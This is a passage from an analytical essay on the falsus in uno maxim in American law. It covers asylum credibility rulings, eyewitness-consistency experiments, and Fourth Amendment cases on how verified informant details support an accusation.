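- The judge must still assess evidence that has independent corroboration.
- Fraudulent documents that a person used to escape persecution may support the claim, since someone fleeing the police may well need a false passport.
- False evidence on a side issue may not be enough to discredit everything else.
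- A false statement in an airport interview may not be enough either, depending on the circumstances.
- A forgery does not count against an applicant who did not know, and had no reason to know, that the document was false.

Most of these limits depend on why the falsehood occurred and whether the same cause is likely to have affected the rest of the evidence. They still leave judges a lot of discretion. In *Hoque v. Holder*, the Second Circuit quoted its own remark in *Siewe* that even ancillary evidence sometimes supports applying the maxim.

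In *Niang v. Mukasey*, Calabresi (2007) ruled that a speculative finding of forgery cannot by itself defeat testimony that is otherwise credible, consistent and compelling. The Ninth Circuit had already ruled that one fraudulent document, even about the heart of a claim, does not necessarily justify disbelief, as Pregerson described in *Muyenga v. Gonzales*.

The limits on the maxim do not cover applicants with true stories who cannot get real documents and submit forged ones because they know judges want documents. As genuine documents become scarcer, more applicants with true stories will be tempted to buy false ones, so a forgery becomes weaker evidence that the story is false. Courts have some reason not to excuse these applicants, because excusing every forger would encourage more forgery. But that argument is about deterrence, and a truthful applicant deported for using a forgery still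 faces the danger they described.

Applicants who confess to a false claim may fare no better. When an applicant named Bah withdrew his original story and offered a new one, the Second Circuit (2010) said that courts should encourage applicants to take back false testimony, but that the agency need not believe what they say next. This is reasonable as a statement about evidence, since the new story comes from the same person with the same interest in staying, but it gives a frightened applicant little reason to confess.

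### From one claim to another

*Li v. Holder* extended disbelief of one claim to a separate one. Enying Li, a Chinese citizen, testified that she had been forced to have an abortion. She also testified that police had raided a church service in her home, held her for about ten days and hit her with an "electric stick".

The immigration judge found two problems with her account of the church. She said she had applied for a passport partly because of trouble with the police over the church, but she had the passport by December 2003 and the raid came in November 2004. She also said she had never been baptised because new members first had to attend for six to twelve months, though she had attended for nineteen. The judge rejected both her claims without making findings about the abortion, and the Board said that her lack of credibility about the church tainted her abortion claim.

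Bea conceded that the inconsistencies did "not touch upon her forced abortion claim". But he reasoned that the same person had testified to both claims, and her testimony was her only evidence for either. He also worried that if judges had to assess each claim separately, applicants would make as many as possible, and someone who lied about three claims could still win on a fourth that nobody had managed to contradict.

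Bea kept the maxim's usual limit to willful and material falsehoods, so faded memories do not trigger it. He added that it does not apply when the witness's truthfulness has no bearing on the claim. His example was a woman whom a judge had disbelieved about religious persecution, and who later feared punishment under China's one-child policy because she had two children. Nobody disputed that she had the children, so her earlier testimony was irrelevant to that claim.

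Christen thought the majority had gone well beyond *Siewe*, in which the Second Circuit had allowed judges to discount uncorroborated evidence. Under the new rule, a judge need not consider the second claim at all. If Li had evidence of the abortion, an appeals court could not assess how the judge had weighed it, because he had made no findings.

Christen seems right on this point. Bea's argument gives the judge good reason to doubt the fourth claim at first, but the judge still has to hear it to know whether it overcomes that doubt. Bea also didn't fully apply his own rule, which requires willful falsehood. He cited contradictions and the judge's doubts, but no finding that Li had lied on purpose, and an honest person might get a passport date wrong.

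Posner and Bea would both excuse innocent mistakes, so they disagree less about the maxim than their language suggests. They differ more over cases where an immigration judge has not clearly decided whether a mistake was innocent. In such a case, Posner ordered a new hearing, and Bea let the decision stand.

### The REAL ID Act of 2005

Kadia and Li both applied for asylum before the REAL ID Act of 2005 took effect. Under the Ninth Circuit's older rule, a judge could disbelieve an applicant only for reasons that went to the heart of the claim. The court developed that rule because immigration judges were rejecting people over small discrepancies that could have come from mistranslation.

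Congress removed the requirement that inaccuracies or falsehoods go to the heart of the claim. Under the Act's credibility clause, a judge may consider an applicant's demeanour, the plausibility and consistency of the account, and any inaccuracies or falsehoods, "without regard to whether" they meet that test. The judge must consider these in light of "the totality of the circumstances, and all relevant factors".

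The First Circuit has treated this clause as a revival of the maxim. Posner was "dubious", because a judge may count a minor error only as part of the whole picture and cannot reject persuasive testimony over a misspelling. His reading fits the text better. The clause goes further than the maxim by covering honest inaccuracies on trivial points, but nothing in it makes one error enough to discredit all of a witness's testimony. The Second Circuit has kept its main limit from *Siewe* under the Act. Under *Qiao Ling Zheng v. Holder*, an immigration judge must still consider independently corroborated evidence.

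### How often honest refugees contradict themselves

Whether minor discrepancies deserve any weight depends on how often truthful people produce them. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002), in *Discrepancies in Autobiographical Memories*, twice interviewed 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees in England. Each described one traumatic and one non-traumatic event. They already had permission to stay, so they had little reason to invent anything.

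Discrepancies between the two accounts were common, and more frequent in peripheral details than in central ones. This suggests that honest applicants are most likely to make the kind of errors that the REAL ID Act newly allowed judges to count. Among refugees with severe post-traumatic stress, discrepancies also increased with the time between interviews, so delays in immigration courts may cause some of the inconsistencies that judges hold against applicants.

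The study was small and had no comparison group of people telling invented stories. It is good evidence that truthful refugees contradict themselves, but it does not show how much more often liars do, if at all, so we cannot say how strongly a contradiction suggests a lie.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that truthful applicants contradict themselves on 5% of the details a judge asks about, that fabricators do so on 10%, and that the slips are independent. If the judge asks about thirty details, about 79% of truthful applicants will contradict themselves at least once, compared with 96% of fabricators. If half of all applicants are fabricators, learning only that an applicant slipped at least once raises the chance of fabrication from 50% to about 55%.

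Learning the exact number of contradictions is much more useful. One contradiction in thirty details lowers the chance of fabrication to about 29%, because fabricators usually make more. Five contradictions raise it to about 89%. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, especially that contradictions are independent, since one confused date can make several others wrong. But they show why a judge should count the details that matched as well as those that did not.

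In *Alam v. Garland* (2021), a larger-than-usual panel of Ninth Circuit judges abandoned the court's rule that it had to uphold a finding of disbelief if even one of the immigration judge's reasons held up. The panel did so because the REAL ID Act requires the court to look at the totality of the circumstances. It declined to set a number of inconsistencies that would always be enough to disbelieve an applicant.

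The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Garland v. Ming Dai* the same year. Ming Dai said that Chinese police had beaten him when he tried to stop them from taking his wife for a forced abortion. He had not disclosed that his wife and daughter had travelled to the United States with him and then gone home. The immigration judge denied his claim without explicitly finding that he had lied, and the Ninth Circuit held that it therefore had to accept his testimony as true. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. It said that an immigration judge "is free to credit part of a witness' testimony without necessarily accepting it all", a passage Bea (2024) quoted in *Singh v. Garland*.

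Although *Ming Dai* was a loss for asylum seekers, this principle can help them too. A judge who may believe part of an account does not have to choose between accepting all of it and rejecting all of it under the maxim. The case also shows how slow the process can be. The Justice Department (2020) petition to the Supreme Court dates the immigration judge's decision to February 2013, more than eight years before the Court ruled.

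### What rests on the same person's word

Applicants who lose sometimes ask the Board to reopen their cases because something has changed. Shouchen Yang first claimed that officials had beaten him for organising complaints about corruption at the Chinese hotel where he worked. An immigration judge disbelieved him. Yang then asked to reopen his case, saying that he had become a Christian and that Chinese authorities had threatened his wife after he tried to mail her religious literature. The Board rejected his new affidavit because he had not overcome the earlier finding that he was not credible.

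*Shouchen Yang v. Loretta E. Lynch* (Chhabria, 2016) held that the Board could not apply the maxim when considering a motion to reopen. Because the maxim is optional, applying it to a particular witness requires a judgment about credibility, which the Board cannot make at that stage in the Ninth Circuit. It must accept the new evidence unless it is "inherently unbelievable". An immigration judge who later heard Yang could still disbelieve him. The Second Circuit allows the Board to use the maxim on a motion to reopen.

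Judge Mary Schroeder agreed with the rule but dissented from the result. She argued that Yang had created the new facts himself after the immigration judge ordered his removal, so they would not help him even if they were true. Her concern is fair, but it is about whether people should benefit from danger they have brought on themselves, not about whether Yang was telling the truth.

The Ninth Circuit seemed to reverse course in 2022, in a case about a man who called himself Garfield Greenwood. He had used several false names and a fraudulent passport, and the court let the Board rely on the old finding against him. But in *Singh v. Garland*, Bea explained that Greenwood had lost because he never proved who he was, so evidence about what might happen to Garfield Greenwood in Jamaica could not help him. His other claims depended on his identity, so the court could reject them without assuming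 that he lied about everything.

Ranjit Singh first sought asylum from India saying that members of a rival Sikh party had beaten him. He contradicted himself about his medical treatment, his party membership and whether his father was alive, and an immigration judge gave his testimony no weight. Years later he said that the police and members of India's ruling party had threatened his family over farmers' protests. The Board rejected the new statement because of the judge's earlier finding, and the court sent the case back.

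Bea, who had also written *Li v. Holder*, told the Board to identify exactly which facts the earlier finding had discredited. If the applicant repeats those facts with only his own word as support, the Board can disregard them. It must consider new facts, and old ones that have independent support. Singh's party membership was an old fact with independent support, because a party representative had sworn to it and the immigration judge had given that affidavit "very limited weight" without rejecting it.

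*Singh* is a rule for deciding who gets another hearing, so it does not settle how much a judge should believe at that hearing. But *Singh* and *Siewe* together give a workable test, under which a proven forgery or lie counts heavily against whatever rests on the same person's word and much less against what independent evidence supports. The judge then has to decide how independent the evidence is. A letter from the applicant's mother comes from someone else, but she may want him to get asylum as much as he does. A hospital's record of a child's birth in the United States is about as independent as evidence gets, and the parent's lies about China do not make it less likely that the child exists.

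## Eyewitness experiments on whether one wrong detail predicts the rest

An immigration judge who catches an applicant in a contradiction seldom learns what actually happened. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses avoid this problem by creating the event themselves. They show people a film of a robbery, ask what they saw and score each answer against the film. They can then check whether a mistake about the robber's jacket predicts mistakes about everything else.

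Many lawyers expect a witness who gets one detail wrong to be wrong about others. Even John Henry Wigmore, who called the falsus in uno jury instruction worthless, wrote that we are ready to infer that a witness who errs on one point "is capable of making an error upon other points". A 1991 cross-examination manual tells lawyers what to do if they find a true inconsistency, "or if you can manufacture one".

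### Scoring accounts against the film

In one of the most direct tests, *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, Brewer, Potter, Fisher and colleagues (1999) showed witnesses a film of a robbery and interviewed them twice, two weeks apart. (This Fisher is the psychologist Ronald Fisher, not the historian of the jury.) They measured consistency both by counting direct contradictions between the interviews and by how far the details agreed. No single measure explained more than 10% of the variation in witnesses' overall accuracy, a correlation of at most about 0.32. Guesses of each witness's accuracy based on contradictions would therefore have errors at most about 5% smaller than guessing the average for everyone.

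Some of the results slightly favour the lawyers. Contradictions and overall agreement together predicted accuracy better than either did alone. Contradictions also correlated more strongly with accuracy in the second interview. But in a test closer to the maxim, the researchers sorted the testimony into five categories: the robber's appearance, the robber's actions, the bystanders' appearance, the bystanders' actions, and objects. Accuracy in one category did not predict accuracy in the others.

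*The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell, 2009) reviews 19 experiments of this kind. The witnesses, mostly college students, watched a videotaped robbery or homicide, or a live event such as a staged confrontation. Most described the event twice, and the researchers sorted their statements into four kinds. The table gives the results of one experiment, which tested 192 witnesses twice.

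| Kind of statement | Example | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | "White male" both times | 95% |
| Forgotten | A baseball hat the first time, no answer the second | 93% |
| New | No answer the first time, a red shirt the second | 87% |
| Contradictory | Clean-shaven the first time, bearded the second | 49% |

At least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, so contradictory statements could hardly have been more accurate. A juror is therefore right to distrust a statement that changed. But witnesses who often contradicted themselves were not much less accurate overall than witnesses who rarely did. Across the experiments, the correlation between the share of a witness's statements that were contradictory and the accuracy of the whole account was generally between 0.00 and 0.35.

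Even 0.35 overstates how well one false statement predicts another, because it compares whole accounts, and averaging over many statements reduces the effect of chance. The error correlation r defined earlier compares two single statements. Suppose witnesses make forty statements each, 10% of all statements are false, and error rates in the two halves of an account correlate at 0.35. The standard formula for averages then puts r at only about 0.03, so finding one false statement would raise the chance that another by the same witness is false from 10% to about 12%.

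An account's overall accuracy includes the contradictory statements themselves, so some correlation between contradictions and accuracy is built in. The researchers in the 192-person experiment removed this effect by looking only at statements that had stayed the same. Witnesses with 12 to 18 inconsistencies got 94% of these right, compared with 96% for witnesses with six or fewer. But nearly all of those inconsistencies were new details, and contradictions made up less than 1% of all answers. The comparison therefore shows that late details barely predict errors elsewhere in an account, but it is much weaker evidence about contradictions.

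The evidence on identifying a culprit is similar. *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decisionmaking* (Berman, 1995) summarises four studies in which witnesses described a person on two occasions and then tried to pick that person out of a set of photographs. The studies included 612 attempts to identify eight people. The correlation between consistency of the descriptions and accuracy of the identifications averaged 0.10, and only two of the eight correlations were statistically significant.

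Fisher, Vrij and Leins (2013), in *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?*, add that the pattern held whether the inconsistencies concerned material or peripheral parts of the crime. Courts limit the maxim to material falsehoods, but among honest witnesses, material errors do not seem to predict further errors any better than peripheral ones do.

The 2009 reviewers advise jurors to judge each statement separately and not to draw conclusions about the witness as a whole from any one of them. This is a sensible default, but it goes a little beyond their data, since some of the correlations were above zero. The evidence is also limited. There were 19 experiments, but most of the research came from two laboratories, and the two replications cited for the finding that accuracy in one category does not predict accuracy in another were conference presentations.

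### Why errors stay separate

Fisher and his co-authors explain these results by what they call the independence of components. A witness processes each part of a robbery, such as the face, the gun and the getaway car, somewhat separately. A witness who barely saw the robber's face may have been staring at the gun, so a mistake about the face is weak evidence that the rest of the memory is wrong.

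People also recall different details when they are asked different questions. In the 192-person experiment, witnesses gave an average of 10.1 new details when the questions changed between interviews and 6.1 when they stayed the same. All but three witnesses gave at least two new details. A different question is usually enough to explain a late detail, though lawyers often suggest that it must have come from the police or the newspapers.

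A more consistent story may even be less accurate. In another experiment, witnesses who described an event within half an hour were less consistent but more accurate than witnesses who waited two weeks.

The form of the question predicted accuracy much better than consistency did. When an interviewer asked witnesses to describe the robber, 97% of what they said was correct after a few minutes and 94% after two weeks. When the interviewer asked narrower questions, such as the colour of the robber's jacket, the figures fell to 70% and 54%. Cross-examination relies heavily on narrow questions, which even good witnesses often get wrong. A wrong answer about the jacket is therefore weak evidence against what the same person said freely.

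The experiments probably understate how much an error predicts in real cases. In the arithmetic at the start, r came entirely from differences between careful and careless sources, and these experiments remove many such differences. Everyone in a group watches the same film from a similar seat and answers similar questions. At a real robbery, one witness may stand beside the till while another watches from across a dark street, and a bad mistake would be a clue that a witness had the worse view. The 2009 reviewers partly accept this, since they expect people who take in an event well to be both more consistent and more accurate. But jurors usually hear where each witness stood, and once they have allowed for the dark street, they should not count a mistake caused by the darkness a second time.

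The experiments also leave out fear and long delays, for ethical and practical reasons. Fisher, Vrij and Leins describe a study that compared the accounts of imprisonment that concentration camp survivors gave in the mid-1940s and again in the mid-1980s. Most memories, especially of central events, stayed the same, but survivors sometimes changed details such as dates and the locations of objects. The Kosovan and Bosnian refugees described earlier showed a similar pattern. Both studies show how honest people's stories change, but neither could check the accounts against a film to see whether the people whose stories changed most were also the least accurate.

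### What mock jurors conclude

People outside the laboratory put far more weight on inconsistency. Potential jurors surveyed by Brewer and colleagues chose contradicting an earlier statement as the strongest sign that a witness on the stand is inaccurate. In related surveys, students, police, prosecutors and defence lawyers all considered inconsistency strong evidence of inaccurate testimony. Police officers also distrust accounts that change from one telling to the next, according to In-Mind's *Seeing and Believing*, an overview of courtroom myths about memory.

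Berman tested how this belief affects verdicts. He showed 200 students and 100 members of the public a 35-minute videotaped robbery trial in which the main evidence was a woman's identification of the defendant. The trial had four versions, which differed only in how she answered four questions in cross-examination: whether the robber seemed nervous or calm, whether he threatened her, where he put the money and whether he wore a gold chain. Berman and Cutler later published the experiment in *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decision Making* (1996).

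| The witness's answers on the four details | Jurors who convicted | Defendant's culpability (0–6) | Witness's effectiveness (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 69% | 3.83 | 4.34 |
| New, missing from her earlier statements | 37% | 3.22 | 3.55 |
| In conflict with her statements before trial | 20% | 2.58 | 2.91 |
| In conflict with her own words on the stand | 20% | 2.56 | 2.71 |

The culpability score combines jurors' estimates of the probability that the defendant committed the robbery with their ratings of each side's case. The effectiveness score combines eight ratings of the witness, including her accuracy, honesty and likability. These eight ratings were closely correlated, so jurors who thought her less accurate also tended to think her less honest and less likable. Jurors seem to have formed one overall opinion of her, as they would under the maxim.

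The mismatch is clearest for new details, which cut the conviction rate almost in half. Nearly every honest witness in the 192-person experiment produced some, so their presence cannot reveal much about an individual honest witness. The number of new details also had a correlation of only −0.05 with overall accuracy.

To estimate how much contradictions should matter to a juror, suppose that 70% of witnesses who pick out a suspect choose the right person, and use the average correlation of 0.10 between consistency and accurate identification. A witness whose consistency is one standard deviation below average would be right about 65% of the time. A witness two standard deviations below, who is less consistent than about 98% of witnesses, would be right about 61% of the time. A careful juror would therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the identification is right by five to nine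 percentage points.

The conviction rate among Berman's jurors fell by 49 percentage points. That figure exaggerates the change in their beliefs, because a verdict is all or nothing and a juror who is barely sure enough to convict needs little persuasion to acquit. The culpability score, which avoids this problem, fell by about a fifth of the scale. Ratings don't convert neatly into probabilities, but it seems likely that the jurors reacted too strongly.

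Honest witnesses rarely contradict themselves four times on simple facts, so the film experiments contain few people like the woman in Berman's trial, and her identification may have been worse than the average correlation implies. If 70% of identifications are right, the word of even a perfectly consistent witness is not enough on its own to convict someone. Yet 69% of the jurors who heard the consistent version convicted. Jurors who trust eyewitnesses too much to begin with might therefore come closer to the truth by overreacting to a contradiction, although their verdicts would then depend on the defence lawyer's skill.

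Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In one, a witness said the criminal had blond hair, then identified a woman whose hair she remembered as dark, and the discrepancy did not change mock jurors' verdicts. In another, which used a written trial summary, inconsistencies made a child witness less credible but did not change verdicts. Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995), using a videotaped cross-examination, found that contradictions about either central or peripheral details made the witness less credible, and that those about central details also led to fewer convictions. These studies used different kinds of inconsistency, so it is hard to know which difference explains the mixed results.

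The jurors in these experiments were all mock jurors, and their verdicts had no real consequences. Berman found that students and members of the public reacted to inconsistency in similar ways, which partly answers the complaint that such research relies on students. But he warned that a short mock trial may exaggerate the effect of inconsistencies, since real jurors hear much more evidence. Jurors might also weigh inconsistencies differently after discussing the case, he noted, and he called for studies of actual trials.

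### Trivial details and confident mistakes

Jurors also make the opposite inference, that a witness who remembers more trivial details must have a better memory for the culprit too. Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus gave mock jurors written court cases in which the two sides' eyewitnesses contradicted each other. In a civil case, the amount of detail in each side's testimony affected which witnesses the jurors believed and how much negligence they found. In a robbery and murder case, a more detailed account from the prosecution's witness affected judgments of guilt. Some jurors gave this inference about memory as their explanation.

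Inferring from one wrong detail that the rest of a witness's account is wrong can fail badly. According to Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Gary Wells and Michael Leippe found in 1981 that people who correctly identified a culprit were less accurate about peripheral details than people who did not. This is probably because someone who studies a thief's face has less time to notice the pictures on the wall. In a later experiment with a videotaped armed robbery, witnesses with a better memory for peripheral details were more likely to pick someone from the line-up but less likely to pick the right person. A lawyer who shows that a witness has forgotten the pictures on the wall may therefore have slightly strengthened the identification, though most jurors will think it weaker.

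It is less certain how reliably trivial details persuade. According to the same review, four later studies found no statistically significant effect of minor details on judgments of a witness's honesty. Those studies don't directly contradict Bell and Loftus, whose jurors seem to have drawn conclusions about memory rather than honesty, but they suggest that the effect depends on what jurors think they are judging.

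A witness's early answers can affect how jurors judge the rest, even without any extra detail. Lewandowsky's *The dark side of easy questions* describes experiments by Michael and Garry that changed only the order in which witnesses answered questions. Jurors were considerably more confident in the accuracy of a witness who started out highly confident than of one who started out unsure. A lawyer who begins by asking for the witness's name and address may make the harder answers that follow somewhat more credible.

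An error can damage a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie, 2007) reports two experiments with college students. In the second, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one hesitantly. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant one more credible. The British Psychological Society's account of the study quotes the researchers' warning that the thirteenth stroke of a clock "will cast the other twelve in doubt", which is close to the maxim.

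This reaction is easier to defend than the reaction to contradictions. A confident mistake shows that the witness's confidence is a poor guide, and jurors had been relying on that confidence for everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of confident witnesses are right 95% of the time when they sound sure, and the other half sound sure about everything and are right 70% of the time. Before any check, a confident statement is right about 83% of the time. After one confident mistake, the witness is probably one of the overconfident half, and the figure drops to about 74%. A hesitant witness's mistake gives jurors less reason to lower their trust, because the hesitation had already warned them that a mistake might happen.

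In a follow-up with two more experiments, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded that a person's credibility depends on whether their beliefs were justified. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, give an example in which a witness confidently identifies a passenger who turns out to have an identical twin. Almost anyone would have made the same mistake, so we can infer little from it about the witness's judgment. A sensible juror would ask why the witness was sure before holding that confidence against him.

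The car-accident experiments don't prove that jurors discount confident mistakes by the right amount. They measured what listeners believed about fictional witnesses, who had no real memories to check. To find out whether a confident error predicts further errors better than a hesitant one, researchers would need to record how sure real witnesses were of each answer and whether it was right.

### Whether liars are different

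A defender of the maxim can object that courts limit it to willful falsehoods, which these experiments did not test. Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell restrict their conclusions to cooperative witnesses who are trying to tell the truth. If a liar's false statements share a motive, one may predict the others much better than one memory error predicts another.

That seems right, but jurors have to decide whether the witness lied before they can apply the maxim, and contradictions are a poor way to find out. Fisher, Vrij and Leins point out that good liars often repeat what they said before, so they may be more consistent than people telling the truth. Looking for contradictions, the usual way to expose a liar in court, could therefore expose mainly honest people with ordinary memories. Other researchers have tested directly whether liars give themselves away by avoiding details that someone could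 check.

Eyewitness reports of crimes also rarely involve deceit, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges. If one eyewitness in twenty is lying, and liars contradict themselves twice as often as honest witnesses, a contradiction raises the chance that a witness is lying from 5% to just under 10%. The figure would be much higher for co-defendants hoping for a lighter sentence, because more of them have a reason to lie. A juror who treats every contradiction as a lie will therefore be wrong much more often about eyewitnesses than about co-defendants.

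These experiments don't test whether one proven lie predicts others. Researchers could test this by showing witnesses a film of a robbery, asking some of them to protect the culprit, and scoring everything they say. If the motive to protect the culprit is the common cause of their lies, those witnesses should make more errors than the others about the culprit's appearance and actions, but not about the weather or the time of day. The result would show which parts of a witness's testimony the motive affects, which matters more to a jury than whether the witness is a liar in general.

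Honest errors can also share a cause, such as contamination of the witness's memory. Wixted, Mickes and Fisher argue in *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* that eyewitness memory is generally reliable when it is uncontaminated. Suppose a witness hears a news report that the robber was a tall man in a green coat who drove off in a van, and later remembers seeing all three details. If the coat turns out to be wrong, jurors who know about the report should also doubt the height and the van.

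## Informants and confessions, where correct details vouch for the rest

Police officers often hear accusations from people they have reason to distrust, or whose names they never learn. An officer can rarely check the accusation itself without searching someone, so he checks other details the person gave, such as an address, a car or a travel date. American judges have argued for more than sixty years about how much correct details like these support the accusation.

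The argument arises because the Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches and arrests. To arrest someone or get a search warrant, police need probable cause, which for a search means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime.

### The man from the Chicago train

On 7 September 1956, Hereford, a paid informant in Denver, told Marsh, a federal narcotics agent, that James Draper had taken a train to Chicago the day before. He said Draper would return by train on the morning of the 8th or the 9th with three ounces of heroin. Hereford described Draper's build, his raincoat, brown slacks and black shoes, and a tan zipper bag, and added that he habitually "walked real fast". Marsh saw nobody like that on the 8th. On the 9th, a man who fitted the whole description stepped off a Chicago train and hurried towards the exit. Marsh arrested him and found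 heroin in his hand.

In *Draper v. United States* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arrest. The Court reasoned that Marsh had verified everything Hereford told him except the heroin, so he had reasonable grounds to believe that too. Hereford's prediction of the amount was off, since the 865 grains Marsh found come to about two ounces, but the Court did not mention the difference.

Hereford had also been giving Marsh tips for about six months, and Marsh had always found them accurate. That record was a reason to think that Hereford did not make things up, but it did not show how he knew about this trip. He died four days after the arrest, so nobody could ask him at the hearing. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, pointed out that walking fast with a zipper bag is not evidence of any crime. He wrote that the officers had only the informer's word and had not tried to find out what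 it was based on.

The value of the clothes as evidence depends on how Hereford knew about them. Justice Byron White later suggested that Draper had probably chosen them in advance so that an accomplice could recognise him. In that case Hereford was part of the deal or close to someone who was, and would have known about the heroin. But according to the 1959 opinion, Hereford described the clothing Draper "was wearing", so he may have just seen Draper leave Denver. Then only the return dates required knowledge of Draper's plans, and a neighbour might have known the dates.

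### Nine verified facts and a tenth

White explained his doubts about *Draper* in *Spinelli v. United States*, the 1969 gambling case quoted earlier on informants who are right about some things. An unnamed informant had told the FBI that William Spinelli was taking bets on two telephones, and had given their numbers. Agents followed Spinelli on five days in August 1965. They saw him drive into St. Louis from Illinois, park near an apartment building and, once, enter an apartment there. The telephone company confirmed that the apartment had two telephones with those numbers, listed under another person's name.

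The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a search warrant. Under *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), a magistrate needed some reason to think the informant was truthful and some account of how he had learned about the crime. The requirements are separate because an honest person can repeat a false rumour. Spinelli's informant had not explained how he knew, and the Court thought that such a thin report could have come from "an offhand remark heard at a neighborhood bar".

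White agreed with the result, but if *Draper* meant that verifying nine facts from a source makes the tenth probable enough for a warrant, he wrote, "I have my doubts about that case". His remark about informants summarized the argument for *Draper*, which he then tested with two examples. In one, a reliable informant says that there is gambling equipment in Apartment 607 and then describes Apartment 201 accurately, which hardly makes him more believable about 607. In the other, the informant reports narcotics in a locked safe in Apartment 300, and the manager confirms everything except what is in the safe. White doubted that this made the narcotics appreciably more likely, since the informant might have heard about the safe from someone else, or guessed.

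In these examples one person makes both statements, and his honesty is not in question. The error correlation between the statements is still close to zero, because knowing the furniture and knowing the contents of the safe require different kinds of access. So an informant's error correlation depends on which two of his statements we compare.

White thought the telephones were better evidence than the furniture. Two lines in an apartment away from home are useful to a bookmaker, so the detail the FBI had verified bore directly on the accusation. The majority replied that many householders allow themselves the "petty luxury" of a second telephone. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, answered that nothing suggested the apartment was large or luxurious enough for that. They were disagreeing about how many ordinary apartments had two telephones in 1965, and neither side had a figure.

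### The letter to Bloomingdale

In May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, a suburb of Chicago, received an anonymous handwritten letter about a local couple, Lance and Sue Gates. The writer said that they lived by selling drugs, most of which they bought in Florida. Sue would drive the car down, leave it there to be loaded and fly home, and Lance would fly down and drive it back. Sue was leaving on 3 May, and Lance would follow in a few days and return with over $100,000 worth of drugs in the trunk. The writer also said that the couple already had over $100,000 worth of drugs in their basement.

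A detective named Mader found the couple's address and learned that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for 5 May. Federal agents watched Lance Gates land and go to a motel room in his wife's name. At seven the next morning, he and a woman drove north. Mader gave a judge these facts and the letter, and the judge issued a warrant for the house and the car. When the couple reached home, about 22 hours after leaving Florida, police found some 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, and more drugs and weapons in the house.

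The Illinois courts excluded this evidence because the letter failed both parts of the *Aguilar* test. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed and abandoned the test. It told magistrates to consider "the totality of the circumstances" instead, so strength on one part could make up for weakness on the other. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, quoted White's remark about informants but left out the two apartments.

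Rehnquist's better argument was that the letter's writer had not only given easily obtained details, such as the address, but had also predicted what other people would do, which is ordinarily hard. Someone who knew the Gateses' travel plans had probably heard them from the couple or from a person they trusted, and might have learned about the drugs in the same way. Rehnquist admitted that a talkative neighbour or travel agent could also have known the plans, but he thought a fair probability was enough.

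One of the letter's predictions was wrong, because Sue Gates was in the car heading north with her husband instead of flying home. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that this "material mistake" made the letter a poor basis for forcing entry into a home. The majority took the correct predictions as support for the letter's claim about drugs, while Stevens took the error as a reason to doubt it. The majority replied that the Court had never required informants to be infallible.

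That reply is right, but it does not address Stevens's best point. He observed that it would have been odd for Sue to drive to Florida, leave the car and fly straight back. It is not odd for a husband to join his wife in Florida and drive home with her, and the highway they took also leads to Disney World. Most of the predictions that came true would therefore also have fit an ordinary holiday, while the prediction that Sue would fly back, which would have distinguished a drug run from a holiday, was wrong.

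The mistake is still not strong evidence that the writer was lying. The letter begins with the couple's usual routine, and someone who had heard them talk about earlier trips could have described that routine correctly without knowing the plan had changed. That person would have known about the drugs too. The majority could also point to Lance's one-night stay, which was a little suspicious even apart from the letter. The case looks close on the facts the judge had.

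### The case against *Gates*

Justice William Brennan, also dissenting, defended the two questions that the Court had stopped requiring magistrates to answer separately. He argued that an informant who is right about most things may well be honest, but that this does not show he learned about the crime in a reliable way. With an anonymous letter, nobody knows anything about the writer's honesty or sources to begin with. Brennan thought the old test structured the magistrate's decision, and he suspected that phrases like "common sense" were "code words" for indulging the police.

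White voted to uphold the warrant but refused to join the majority's opinion. He would have kept the old test and allowed verified details to satisfy it if they suggested inside information. He also objected to letting an informant's honesty make up for silence about his sources. The Court had repeatedly held that a police officer's bare belief does not justify a warrant, however honest and experienced the officer is, so it would be strange if an honest informant's bare belief did. In an article published that autumn, L. Rayner argued that courts would now be more likely to find probable cause on evidence they had previously thought inadequate.

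The majority had practical reasons for the change. Many of the people who issue warrants are not lawyers, and some courts had applied the old test absurdly. In one Illinois case, a proven informant who knew what cocaine looked like reported seeing some, but the court threw out the warrant because nobody had explained how he could tell it from sugar or salt. White thought higher courts could correct such decisions without dropping the test. I think Brennan and White have the better argument, at least as a matter of inference. An honest informant can still be repeating a rumour, so a magistrate who weighs everything together still has to ask how the informant knew.

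The dissenters also worried about hindsight. Stevens suspected that the marijuana had influenced the majority's view of the letter, and in 1959 Douglas had complained that it is hard to enforce a rule that frees someone caught red-handed. The cases that reach appeal courts are also a skewed sample. People usually challenge a search in a criminal trial because police found something, so most of these cases involve tips that turned out to be right. We cannot use them to estimate how often an informant gets the checkable details right and the accusation wrong, and none of these opinions includes a figure.

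### What a stranger could see

The later cases involved brief stops, for which police need only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), an anonymous caller told Montgomery police that Vanessa White would leave a particular apartment at a particular time. The caller said she would drive a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight to Dobey's Motel, with about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers found the car, saw a woman get into it and followed her along the most direct route to the motel. They stopped her just short of it, searched the car with her consent and found marijuana in an attaché case. They later found a few milligrams of cocaine in her purse.

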